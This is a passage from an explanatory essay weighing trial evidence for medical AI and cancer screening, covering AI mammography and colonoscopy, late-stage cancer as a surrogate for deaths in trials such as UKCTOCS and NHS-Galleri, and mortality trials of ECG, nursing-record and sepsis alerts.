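Lehnen's study, whose software used the same algorithm as MASAI's, also raises concerns about the type of cancer AI finds. Of the 115 cancers, 10 were found only because of the AI. One was DCIS and nine were luminal A. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four triple-negative ones. Finding the 10 extra cancers meant recalling 149 more women. These numbers are small, but they are more consistent with length bias than with the hope that AI will catch fast-growing tumours, and they suggest that MASAI's result of 16 triple-negative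 cancers against 6 was partly luck.

A second randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, reported its main results in December 2026. The researchers used AI to select women with normal mammograms whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly offered some of them an MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, an earlier report from the trial, is the source of the 64 extra cancers per 1,000 scans mentioned above. It defines the main outcome as having, within 27 months, an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes. Hall (2026) writes in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that "early detection failure" was more than five times less common among the women who had MRI.

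That is a far larger effect than MASAI's, and a reduction in large or spreading tumours is harder to dismiss than an increase in small ones. But both groups had high AI scores and only one had MRI, so the trial measured the effect of MRI in women chosen by AI. The AI picked out a group small enough to scan and with enough hidden cancers to make scanning worthwhile. Part of the effect is also automatic, because a tumour that MRI finds at the start can't become an interval cancer later, whether or not finding it helps the woman.

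England began a much bigger trial in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. This is still somewhat short of the million or more needed to reliably confirm a 12% fall in interval cancers, and a trial large enough to measure an effect on deaths would be even harder to run.

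### AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any suspicious growths, called polyps. AI software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. Most bowel cancers develop from a type of polyp called an adenoma, so removing adenomas can prevent cancer. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

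AI reliably raises this rate. Sánchez describes a trial by Repici and colleagues in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients, and another by Pu Wang and colleagues in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. In a 2024 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials with about 36,000 patients and found an average rate of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Few medical uses of AI have such consistent evidence from randomised trials.

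The extra adenomas are mostly small. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, doctors found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with AI and 26.5% without, and adenomas of 6 to 9 mm in 10.6% with AI and 5.8% without. Growths are called advanced if they are large or look abnormal enough under the microscope. These are much more likely to turn into cancer, but AI makes little difference to how many of them doctors find. In the pooled trials, doctors found 0.16 advanced growths per colonoscopy with AI and 0.15 without. A Spanish trial published in 2023 by Carolina Mangas-Sanjuan and colleagues studied 3,213 people at high risk because a stool test had found blood. Doctors found advanced growths in 34.8% of patients with AI and 34.6% without.

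The extra small adenomas found with AI are another example of length bias. Small adenomas are common and most never become cancer, while dangerous adenomas tend to be big enough for a careful doctor to see unaided. The software also flags growths that aren't adenomas. In the pooled trials, doctors using AI removed almost two more harmless polyps for every ten colonoscopies.

### From adenomas to cancers

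The argument that finding more adenomas is valuable relies largely on a 2014 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine* by Douglas Corley and colleagues. They followed patients after 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors. Each additional percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that a patient would develop bowel cancer before the next colonoscopy was due. If the same were true of detection with AI, an eight-point increase in the rate would mean about 22% fewer of these cancers.

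The link between higher detection rates and fewer cancers may not hold when software raises the rate. A doctor with a high detection rate probably also withdraws the camera slowly, insists on a clean bowel and removes polyps completely. These habits help to find or remove dangerous growths as well as tiny ones. Software that adds mainly tiny adenomas raises the detection rate without changing these habits, so an eight-point increase from software could prevent fewer cancers than an eight-point difference between doctors.

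No trial has followed patients long enough to show whether AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer, so Halvorsen and colleagues used a simulation, published in *BMJ Medicine* in 2025. They modelled 100,000 Europeans in their sixties who each had one screening colonoscopy. Over ten years, 824 developed bowel cancer without AI and 713 with it, a reduction of 13%, or about one cancer avoided per 900 people screened. The uncertainty range, from 430 fewer cancers to 210 more, includes no benefit. The result also depended heavily on the modellers' assumption about how much cancer is prevented by finding adenomas, which is itself in doubt.

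The model's estimate of the extra work is more certain. Doctors ask patients with adenomas to return for repeat colonoscopies, sooner if they had several. In the model, AI increased the number of people having these follow-ups from about 26,500 to 32,800. For every cancer avoided, 57 more people would need follow-up, each with another day of bowel preparation and a small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel.

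### Two guideline panels

A guideline panel convened by *The BMJ* worked alongside the modellers and in 2025 made a weak recommendation against routine use of AI in colonoscopy, meaning that it expected most well-informed patients to decline AI but a good many to reasonably want it. The panel thought the reduction in cancer was small and uncertain, while the additional follow-up was almost certain.

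The American Gastroenterological Association considered much the same trials in the same year and made no recommendation for or against using AI in colonoscopy. Its panel agreed that AI leads doctors to find more adenomas, but had very little confidence in any estimate of the effect on bowel cancer or deaths. It was also concerned about cost and the extra colonoscopies.

Neither panel accepted a higher adenoma detection rate as sufficient reason to use the software. They differed mainly on what to do when the evidence is insufficient. The BMJ panel put the burden of proof on the new technology, while the American panel left the choice to doctors and patients. I think the BMJ panel's approach is better for a public screening programme, where extra follow-up for some patients makes others wait longer. A private patient who doesn't mind another colonoscopy could reasonably choose to have the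 software used.

Hospitals could change their follow-up rules so that one or two tiny adenomas no longer brought a patient back early. AI would then add much less work relative to any cancers it prevented.

Relying on the software may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics started using it routinely. The study compared periods before and after the change, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain the drop. If the doctors did become less observant, some patients would be worse off whenever the AI was switched off. Trials comparing colonoscopies with and without AI would also overstate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group would be performing below their former standard.

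## Stage at diagnosis as a substitute for deaths

Trials of AI rarely count deaths because deaths take so long to accumulate. *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, a paper on the design of a trial of a cancer blood test, lists earlier trials of ovarian, bowel and lung screening that took at least 15 years to publish the effect on deaths. By then a software developer will have replaced its product several times. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, an earlier result measured in place of the one that matters to patients. In MASAI, the surrogate was interval cancers. The usual choice in cancer screening is stage at diagnosis, which runs from stage I, a small tumour confined to the organ where it began, to stage IV, a cancer that has spread to distant organs. Stages III and IV count as late, or advanced, cancer.

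### When stage predicts deaths

A surrogate has to be related to death in individual patients, and a test's effect on the surrogate has to predict the test's effect on deaths (Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy, 2026, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*).

Stage at diagnosis strongly predicts an individual patient's survival. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) gives five-year survival for ovarian cancer as over 90% for women diagnosed at stage I, 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV. But finding a cancer at stage I instead of stage III doesn't necessarily give the patient a typical stage I patient's chances. The Galleri design paper describes two reasons why earlier detection might not help. A cancer may be "born to be bad", so aggressive that it resists treatment even when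 found early. Or patients may do about equally well at either stage, so starting treatment sooner makes no difference.

Suppose that neither problem arises, and that every cancer moved from late to early takes on the outlook of other early cancers. Then:

deaths avoided = late cancers avoided × (fatality of late cancers − fatality of early cancers)

Suppose that without screening, 50 of 10,000 people would be diagnosed with late cancer, which kills 80% of patients, and another 50 with early cancer, which kills 20%. In total, 50 people would die. If screening catches 10 of the late cancers early and their fatality drops to 20%, it prevents 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 deaths, so a 20% fall in late cancers produces a 12% fall in deaths. If those 10 cancers are so aggressive that finding them earlier doesn't change the outcome, screening prevents no deaths. A researcher who recorded only stage at diagnosis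 would see the same result in both cases.

### The share of cancers found late, and the number

Researchers can report late-stage cancers as a share of all cancers diagnosed or as a number per person in the trial. Overdiagnosis lowers the share without benefiting patients, because harmless cancers are nearly always early-stage and add to the total diagnosed. The table compares two screening tests in the same 10,000 people. The only effect of one test is to find 25 more harmless cancers, and the only effect of the other is to find 10 cancers at an early stage instead of a late one.

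| | No screening | Adds 25 harmless cancers | Moves 10 cancers to an earlier stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cancers | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| Late cancers | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Late cancers as a share of all cancers | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Late cancers per 10,000 people | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Deaths from the cancer | 50 | 50 | 44 |

Both tests cut the share of late cancers from 50% to 40%, but only one prevents any deaths. The number of late cancers per 10,000 people distinguishes them. Because the share does not, Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy consider it "almost never appropriate" as an endpoint. The Ningbo hospital also reported a share, with 14 of about two dozen pancreatic cancers at an early stage.

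A sensitive test finds some cancers that are already advanced but not yet causing symptoms, so at first the screened group may have more late cancers than the control group. Before comparing late cancers per person, researchers have to wait at least one screening interval after the last test for the equivalent cancers to appear in the control group.

### Ovarian screening in 200,000 women

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) is the best-known case in which screening shifted diagnosis to an earlier stage but did not reduce deaths. Between 2001 and 2005 it recruited 202,638 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A computer assigned a quarter of them to annual blood tests, a quarter to annual ultrasound scans and half to no screening.

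The blood test measured CA125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release. An algorithm compared each woman's result with her own earlier ones to detect a significant rise, rather than applying one cut-off to everyone. Women with a normal result came back a year later, those at intermediate risk had another blood test after three months, and those at high risk had another blood test and an ultrasound within six weeks. Screening continued until the end of 2011, and women had a median of eight annual screens. A committee that didn't know which group each woman was in decided the stage of each cancer and the cause of each death.

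By the end of 2014, deaths from ovarian cancer were 11% lower in the blood-test group. The difference could have been due to chance, but it seemed to be widening, so the researchers followed the women until June 2020, a median of 16.3 years after they joined. The table compares the results for the blood-test group with those for the unscreened group, which are halved because that group was twice as large.

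| | Unscreened, halved | Blood tests | Change in rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I | 106 | 155 | +47% (+20% to +81%) |
| Stage II | 36 | 42 | +16% (−21% to +69%) |
| Stage III | 255 | 242 | −4% (−18% to +11%) |
| Stage IV | 104 | 78 | −25% (−42% to −2%) |
| Deaths from ovarian or tubal cancer | 309 | 296 | −4% (−17% to +10%) |

An early report of this trial could have announced nearly 50% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group. But deaths barely differed between the two groups, and the gap had stopped widening. From 2015 onwards, the death rate was 5% higher in the blood-test group, again a difference that chance could easily explain. In the ultrasound group, where screening didn't change the stage at diagnosis, 291 women died, five fewer than in the blood-test group. Menon and colleagues concluded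 that doctors should not offer ovarian screening to the general population and that future trials should use deaths as their main outcome.

### Why so few deaths were avoided

The blood-test group had 522 cancers, compared with about 508 in an equal number of unscreened women. The extra early cancers therefore mostly replaced late ones, so overdiagnosis does not explain the result. In the early lung screening trials, by contrast, the screened groups had many more cancers in total and no fewer late ones.

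However, the fall in late cancers was small. Most ovarian cancers cause symptoms only at stage III, and screening hardly reduced diagnoses at that stage. The combined rate of stage III and IV cancers fell by 10%, and the confidence interval included no change. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis of breast screening trials. Deaths did not fall in the trials that reduced late cancers by less than 10%, but fell by an average of 28% in those that reduced them by at least 20%.

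Most ovarian cancer deaths come from high-grade serous cancer, an aggressive type. *Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) examined this type separately and reported advanced disease in 75% of the women who had it in the blood-test group and 86% in the unscreened group. But early detection offers less protection against it than the overall survival figures suggest. Among unscreened women with this type, it killed 51% of those diagnosed at stage I or II and 91% of those diagnosed later.

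The blood-test group had about 27 fewer advanced high-grade serous cancers than expected from the unscreened group. Multiplying this by the 40-point difference in fatality, as in the formula above, gives a rough estimate of 11 deaths avoided, or less than 4% of the 309 expected. The actual difference was 13. Stage may therefore have predicted deaths quite well in UKCTOCS, but the predicted benefit was too small for even a trial of 200,000 women to distinguish from no benefit.

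In 2021 the researchers had favoured a bleaker explanation, that the cancers moved to an earlier stage had a poor outlook however early doctors found them. They cited the death rate from the cancer among stage I patients, which was 14.8% in the blood-test group and 9.4% in the unscreened group. The later analysis suggests that a difference in cancer types explains this gap. Among women with stage I high-grade serous cancer, fatality was nearly the same in the two groups, at 49% and 47%, but this type made up about a quarter of stage I cancers in the blood-test group and only a sixth in the unscreened group.

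Gaps in treatment may have reduced the benefit of earlier diagnosis. More women in the blood-test group had surgery as their first treatment (61% against 42%), and surgeons more often removed all visible tumour (46% against 30%). But the share who received combination chemotherapy, the recommended drug treatment, was about the same in both groups. Of the 14 women in the blood-test group with the earliest high-grade serous cancers, only two received it. Guidelines did not recommend chemotherapy for all such women until after 2013, by which time screening had ended.

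The doctors also saw women whose CA125 was rising but whose scans looked normal, a difficulty that anyone using REDMOD would recognise. Modelling suggests that most aggressive ovarian cancers are only 0.4 to 1.3 cm across at stage I, which is hard to see reliably on a scan. Menon and colleagues say in hindsight that doctors could have intervened sooner for these women.

Quicker action still might not have been enough. High-grade serous cancer often begins as a tiny lesion in a fallopian tube, and cells from it can fall into the abdomen and become cancerous there. Models suggest that such a lesion takes six or seven years to become an invasive cancer, which then spreads rapidly. A test that detects only invasive cancer may therefore leave little time to prevent stage III disease.

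When the researchers counted deaths among all the women in the trial, they found no difference between the blood-test group and the unscreened group. Among women with high-grade serous cancer, however, 21% of those in the blood-test group had not died of it eighteen years after joining the trial, compared with 14% in the unscreened group. Menon and colleagues advise against using either stage or better treatment in place of deaths in ovarian screening trials.

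### NHS-Galleri

Late-stage cancers were the main endpoint of NHS-Galleri, the first randomised trial to report results for a blood test that screens for many cancers. The American company GRAIL makes the test, Galleri, and paid for the trial. Tumours shed DNA fragments into the blood, and chemical marks on these fragments, called methylation, differ between cancerous and healthy tissue. A machine-learning classifier uses the pattern of these marks to predict whether a person has cancer and, if so, where in the body it is.

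Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published the main results in September in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. The trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England in 2021 and 2022. Participants gave blood at up to three annual visits. The laboratory tested samples from a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. Nurses contacted only people who tested positive and referred them to the NHS's urgent cancer clinics, so the other participants didn't know which group they were in. The researchers then counted diagnoses in the national cancer registry until July 2025, a median of 17 months after the third visit.

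The main endpoint was the rate of stage III and IV cancers of 12 types, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer, that together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The researchers chose the rate rather than the share of cancers diagnosed at these stages because overdiagnosis can lower the share without reducing the number of late-stage cancers. Their simulations had projected that the rate would fall by about 20%.

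| Cancers of the 12 types | Tested | Control | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.30) |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | 1.25 |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| Stage III or IV, main endpoint | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) |

The totals in the last row differ slightly from the sums of the rows above because the main analysis classified a few patients differently. The number of late cancers did not fall, and the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 8%. Stage IV cancers fell by 53, but stage III cancers rose by 73.

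Reporting only the share of cancers that were late could have made the failed trial look like a modest success. Among cancers with a recorded stage, 52% were late in the tested group and 55% in the control group, even though the tested group had more late cancers.

*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 937 of the classifier's 1,801 positive results, or 52%, led to a cancer diagnosis within a year, a high positive predictive value for a test of people without symptoms. When it found a cancer, its first prediction of the location was right 87% of the time. But it detected only 31% of all cancers diagnosed within a year of a test, and those it missed were mostly early. Of the cancers it found, 39% were at stage I or II. A small tumour sheds little DNA, so a test of this kind may have trouble finding a cancer early enough to change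 its stage at diagnosis.

### The investigators' case

The trial's investigators emphasise the stage IV result. In NHS-Galleri's announcement, Charles Swanton, one of the two chief investigators, calls the reduction clinically meaningful because there is "a real gulf in outlook" between stage IV and earlier disease. The reduction in stage IV cancers of the 12 types also grew, from 9% in the first round to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. The first round of any screening programme finds a backlog of existing cancers, so Sasieni and colleagues argue that the later rounds are a better guide to how an established programme would work.

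The researchers offer two explanations for the additional stage III cancers. Some may be cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV. Others may have counterparts in the control group that have not yet caused symptoms, in which case longer follow-up would raise the control group's total. They also point out that 225 people in the tested group learned of their cancer through an emergency visit, compared with 286 in the control group. Patients diagnosed in an emergency tend to die sooner than other patients with the same type and stage of cancer.

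GRAIL presented the results in much the same way. CLP Magazine's report on the company's announcement opens with a 26% reduction in metastatic cancer by the third round and only later mentions the missed endpoint.

### How far the stage IV result can go

The 14% reduction over the whole trial is a fairer summary than the 26%. The analysis plan required the researchers to stop formal testing after the main endpoint failed, and they warn against using the confidence intervals for the other results as tests. Comparing single rounds is also biased, because cancers diagnosed in the first round can't appear in later ones, which lowers the later counts in the tested group even if the test only moved those diagnoses forward. The ratio for all late cancers follows this pattern, falling from 1.19 in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 0.88 in the third. For stage IV the ratio was already below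 1 in the first round, so earlier diagnosis of the same stage IV cancers probably can't account for the whole fall.

Longer follow-up should help the tested group as more cancers appear in the control group, but this alone is unlikely to produce the 20% reduction in late cancers that the trial was designed to find. Doctors diagnosed 1,421 people with the 12 types of cancer in the tested group and 1,298 in the control group, a difference of 123. Suppose that all 123 extra cancers have counterparts in the control group that will appear later, and that 55% of these will be late, the same share as among the control group's other cancers. The control group would then gain about 68 late cancers, and the tested group's rate would end up about 7% lower than the control group's. If all 123 were late, it would be 13% lower. Chance could shift these figures in either direction, and further rounds of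 testing might produce a larger reduction.

The benefit of diagnosing a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV also depends on the type of cancer. In bowel and lung screening, much of the fall in deaths comes from fewer stage IV cancers. But in the unscreened group of UKCTOCS, high-grade serous ovarian cancer killed 94% of women diagnosed at stage IV and 90% of those diagnosed at stage III, so diagnosis at stage III instead of stage IV would save very few of them. NHS-Galleri was too small to give reliable results for each type of cancer.

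The extra early cancers are just as hard to interpret. Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell earlier detection from overdiagnosis, though they think overdiagnosis is unlikely, partly because tumours that shed DNA tend to be aggressive. If they are right, a stage II cancer found because it sheds a lot of DNA may be more dangerous than a typical stage II cancer. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy warn that when a test preferentially finds aggressive cancers, stage alone will probably overestimate the effect on deaths.

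Outside reactions were less positive than the investigators'. The editorial published with the results in *The New England Journal of Medicine* gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test is ready for population-wide screening, as quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026), a physician, in his newsletter post *Grail multicancer early detection test*. An FDA advisory committee was split over the test, according to McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?*. Even Swanton's own research centre, the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, says in *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer* that confirming a benefit will take longer follow-up, including data on deaths.

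### Waiting for the deaths

The researchers will first repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of diagnoses. They then plan to analyse cancer deaths three and six years after the final trial visit, using data up to about mid-2027 and mid-2030.

Even then, the trial may be too small to show whether screening reduces cancer deaths. Before the results came out, Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues (2025) modelled the trial in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*. They estimated that late cancers would fall by 6% to 23% over three years and cancer deaths by 6% to 9% over five, mostly because of lung and bowel cancer. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 4,500 cancer deaths across its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8% reduction. NHS-Galleri had recorded cancer in about 7,000 people by July 2025, and many of them will survive.

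An inconclusive result in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that the test doesn't save lives. Health services would still know only that the test changes stage at diagnosis, with no reliable way to estimate from that how it affects deaths.

### Comparing stage and deaths in earlier trials

One way to estimate how far a reduction in late-stage cancers translates into fewer deaths is to look at trials that measured both. In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Xiaoshuang Feng and colleagues compared the two reductions across 39 cancer screening trials. The correlation was strong for lung and ovarian cancer, moderate for breast cancer and weak for bowel and prostate cancer. Feng and colleagues concluded that late-stage cancer could be a suitable substitute for deaths in some cancers but not in others.

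In *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, one of the researchers told The Cancer Letter that multi-cancer tests detect many cancers for which nobody knows how stage at diagnosis relates to deaths, and that combining these cancers makes it hard to predict deaths from the total. GRAIL stood by its endpoint and replied that the analysis was about screening for single cancers. Both sides accept that the earlier trials differed from trials of multi-cancer tests, but without evidence from similar trials, GRAIL has to justify its endpoint in some other way.

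Two other reviews used the same approach and reached quite different conclusions. Dai and colleagues found a strong association between late-stage cancer and mortality across 33 trials. Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) covered 57 trials in the largest review, *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, and considered why the results differed. The reviewers had included different trials, defined advanced cancer differently and measured the two endpoints at different times.

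### Simulated trials with a known answer

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy suspected that correlation was the wrong way to test whether stage can substitute for deaths, so they tried it on simulated trials where they already knew the answer. In one set, a cancer moved to an early stage became only as deadly as other early cancers, which made stage a perfect surrogate. In another, screening reduced the number of late cancers but the ones it moved stayed just as deadly, so stage was useless as a surrogate. They based the size of the trials and the fatality of the cancers loosely on the trials in Feng's review.

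| Cancer | Feng and colleagues, real trials | Simulated correlation, perfect surrogate | Simulated correlation, useless surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | Strong | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Ovary | Strong | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Breast | Moderate | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Bowel | Weak | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Prostate | Weak | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| All simulated trials | | 0.61 | 0.41 |

A useless surrogate correlated more strongly with lung cancer deaths than a perfect surrogate did with breast cancer deaths. For prostate cancer, a perfect surrogate's correlation with deaths dropped from 0.70 to 0.38 when follow-up was short.

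Chance differences between trial groups can make reductions in late cancer correlate with reductions in deaths, even when a test saves no lives. Suppose a test cuts late cancers by 20% in every trial but never prevents a death. In one trial, the screened group happens to include fewer people who were heading for late cancer, so it has 35% fewer late cancers than the control group, and fewer deaths because late cancers are deadly. In another trial, the screened group happens to include more such people, so it has as many late cancers as the control group and more deaths. Across the trials, larger reductions in late cancer then go with larger reductions in deaths.

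Chance also weakens the correlation, even for a perfect surrogate, because most trials have too few deaths to measure the effect on deaths precisely. When screening worked and stage was a perfect surrogate, 76% of simulated trials showed a statistically significant effect on late cancers, but only 37% showed one on deaths. For ovarian cancer, the figures were 80% and 47%. The researchers therefore reject the common view that UKCTOCS proves that stage is a bad surrogate. Even with a perfect surrogate, a significant change in stage should often occur without a significant change in deaths, and the stage IV comparison in UKCTOCS was not planned in advance.

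The rough calculation of 11 deaths avoided supports them on this point. But it doesn't make stage much more useful to someone deciding whether to offer ovarian screening, because a 25% fall in stage IV cancers sounds far more impressive than 11 fewer deaths among 50,000 women over more than a decade.

Fitting a line through the trials worked better than calculating a correlation. The researchers used the line to predict the effect on deaths when late cancers fell by 15%. The upper end of the confidence interval averaged 0.93 with a perfect surrogate and 1.03 with a useless one. A value below 1 rules out the possibility of no benefit.

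But even a reliable line from past trials can mislead about a new one. The researchers give the example of attendance, which will look like an excellent surrogate if a screening test works, because trials with better attendance will prevent more deaths. But in a new trial, almost everyone could attend and still not benefit, because the hospitals can't cope with the positive results and patients wait so long that their symptoms appear first.

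### Checking the causes

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy propose checking each link between stage and death directly, in seven steps:

1. Use cancer registries to check that late cancers are much deadlier than early ones, for example by at least 30 percentage points over five years.
2. Check that late cancers cause a large share of the deaths, such as half or more.
3. Run the new test on people at the time of an ordinary diagnosis and follow them, to see whether the cancers it can detect are deadlier than others at the same stage.
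4. In the trial, predict deaths from both stage and test result if detectable cancers have a different outlook.
5. In a pilot programme, compare survival at each stage between people whose cancer was found by screening, people whose cancer appeared between screens and people who were never screened.
6. Monitor the time from screening to treatment.
7. Monitor the quality of that treatment.

The researchers would allow a pilot programme to begin before the data on deaths arrive if a trial shows a clear benefit on a surrogate that has passed the early checks, and if the likely benefits outweigh the harms and costs. They would still require the trial to follow its participants for longer. They call their suggested thresholds arbitrary.

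All three have a stake in the matter because they work on trials that use late cancer as an endpoint, and Sasieni is also the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri and a paid adviser to GRAIL. Anyone can check their criticism of correlations by rerunning the simulations, since they published the code. The case for starting pilots early deserves more caution because it rests on a judgement about how much harm a health service should risk while it waits. Survival comparisons in a pilot would also bring back lead-time bias, length bias and the bias from the better health of people who attend.

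NHS-Galleri is well suited to the fourth step because it stored the control group's blood. Researchers can test those samples now to find out which of that group's cancers Galleri would have detected, then compare the outlook for detectable and undetectable cancers at each stage.

Developers of AI for scans could take the third step at little cost, using images that hospitals already have. For pancreatic cancer, the first two steps are fairly secure, since most patients have advanced disease at diagnosis, and advanced disease is much deadlier than localised disease. Mayo Clinic could run REDMOD on scans of patients diagnosed through symptoms and compare how long flagged and unflagged patients at the same stage lived. If flagged patients die sooner, a possible concern with Galleri too, diagnosis at an earlier stage will help them less than it seems to. If they live longer, length bias is the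 more likely problem, because some of them would have done comparatively well even with a late diagnosis.

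## Trials that counted deaths

Researchers testing AI on patients already in hospital can often count deaths instead of using a surrogate endpoint, because enough of these patients die within weeks. Several trials have done this.

### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

A team at Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center trained a neural network to read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimate the patient's risk of death. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's trial of the network on 15,965 hospital patients treated by 39 doctors. Doctors of patients in the intervention group received an AI report, with a warning if the risk score was above the 95th percentile. The software also scored control patients, but their doctors saw the results only after the trial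 ended, according to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about 56 fewer deaths among roughly 8,000 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). This is a difference in mortality, so lead-time bias, length bias and overdiagnosis can't explain it. Chance is harder to rule out because the upper limit of the confidence interval is close to 1.

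Most of the benefit was among the roughly 9% of patients with high-risk ECGs, which makes sense because doctors had no warning to act on for the rest. Of these high-risk patients, 16% died in the intervention group and 23% in the control group, or one fewer death for every 14 patients flagged. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, calls this as good as or better than medicine's most effective treatments. He had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI and found none whose main goal was to reduce deaths.

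It is less clear how the alerts prevented deaths. Flagged patients received more intensive care. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is probably one or two deaths instead of about 16. No alert is likely to prevent nine in ten cardiac deaths, so luck must have contributed. But cardiac deaths account for only about two of the seven percentage points by which mortality fell, and the rest of the reduction came from other causes. In the control group, a high score also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer. The software may therefore have worked as a general measure of how ill a patient was, prompting doctors to look again at people who were sicker than they seemed.

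The trial needs repeating elsewhere because it took place in only two hospitals and some of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military adopt the software. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for studies up to the end of May 2026 and included nine, but none was a repeat of the trial by another group.

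The Taiwanese researchers have since tested a different ECG program, which looks for a weakly pumping heart. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 inpatients by medical record number. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the AI and 1.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days were about the same, at 4.3% and 4.5%. This is weak evidence about whether the diagnoses were useful, because the AI group had only about 28 more of them. Even if each had saved a life, the difference would have been hard to detect in a trial with some 600 deaths. Drugs for a weak heart also usually take longer than 30 days to make much difference.

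### Alerts from nurses' records

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the blood pressure or blood tests change. They then check on the patient more often and write more notes. A program called CONCERN looks for this extra activity and shows doctors and nurses a green, yellow or red icon for each patient. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested it in 74 hospital units in the northeastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). They randomly chose half of the units to show the icon and compared 60,893 admissions between the two groups.

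The main result was a 36% lower risk of death in hospital (hazard ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the alerts and 0.95% without, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* also leads with the reduction in deaths.

These figures leave out some deaths. In each group, the reported numbers of deaths, live discharges, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases and unplanned transfers to intensive care add up to the number of admissions. The researchers must therefore have counted each admission once, under whichever event came first. A patient who developed sepsis, moved to intensive care and died there would count as a sepsis case, not among the 181 deaths with alerts or the 265 without.

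This matters because the alerts changed how often the other events occurred. Based on the adjusted ratios, units with alerts had roughly 100 fewer deaths and roughly 100 more unplanned transfers to intensive care than expected. Some of the transferred patients probably died later, and those deaths weren't counted. But fewer patients in these units had sepsis as their first event, so leaving out later deaths could favour either group.

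The researchers also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any of the measured events. An alert might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, who would then drop out of the analysis. CONCERN may well save lives, but the total number of deaths among everyone admitted would be much better evidence of that.

Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, mention a large randomised trial in which an accurate AI system failed to improve patients' outcomes. Their own study covered 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals before and after the introduction of a cardiac arrest alert. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that deaths in hospital were 15% lower once the alert was in use. But they did not assign patients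 at random, so other changes in care over the same years could have contributed. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the software.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat at once with antibiotics and fluids. Deaths from sepsis are common enough that effects on mortality are easy to study. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies in which 14% of patients died, and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts.

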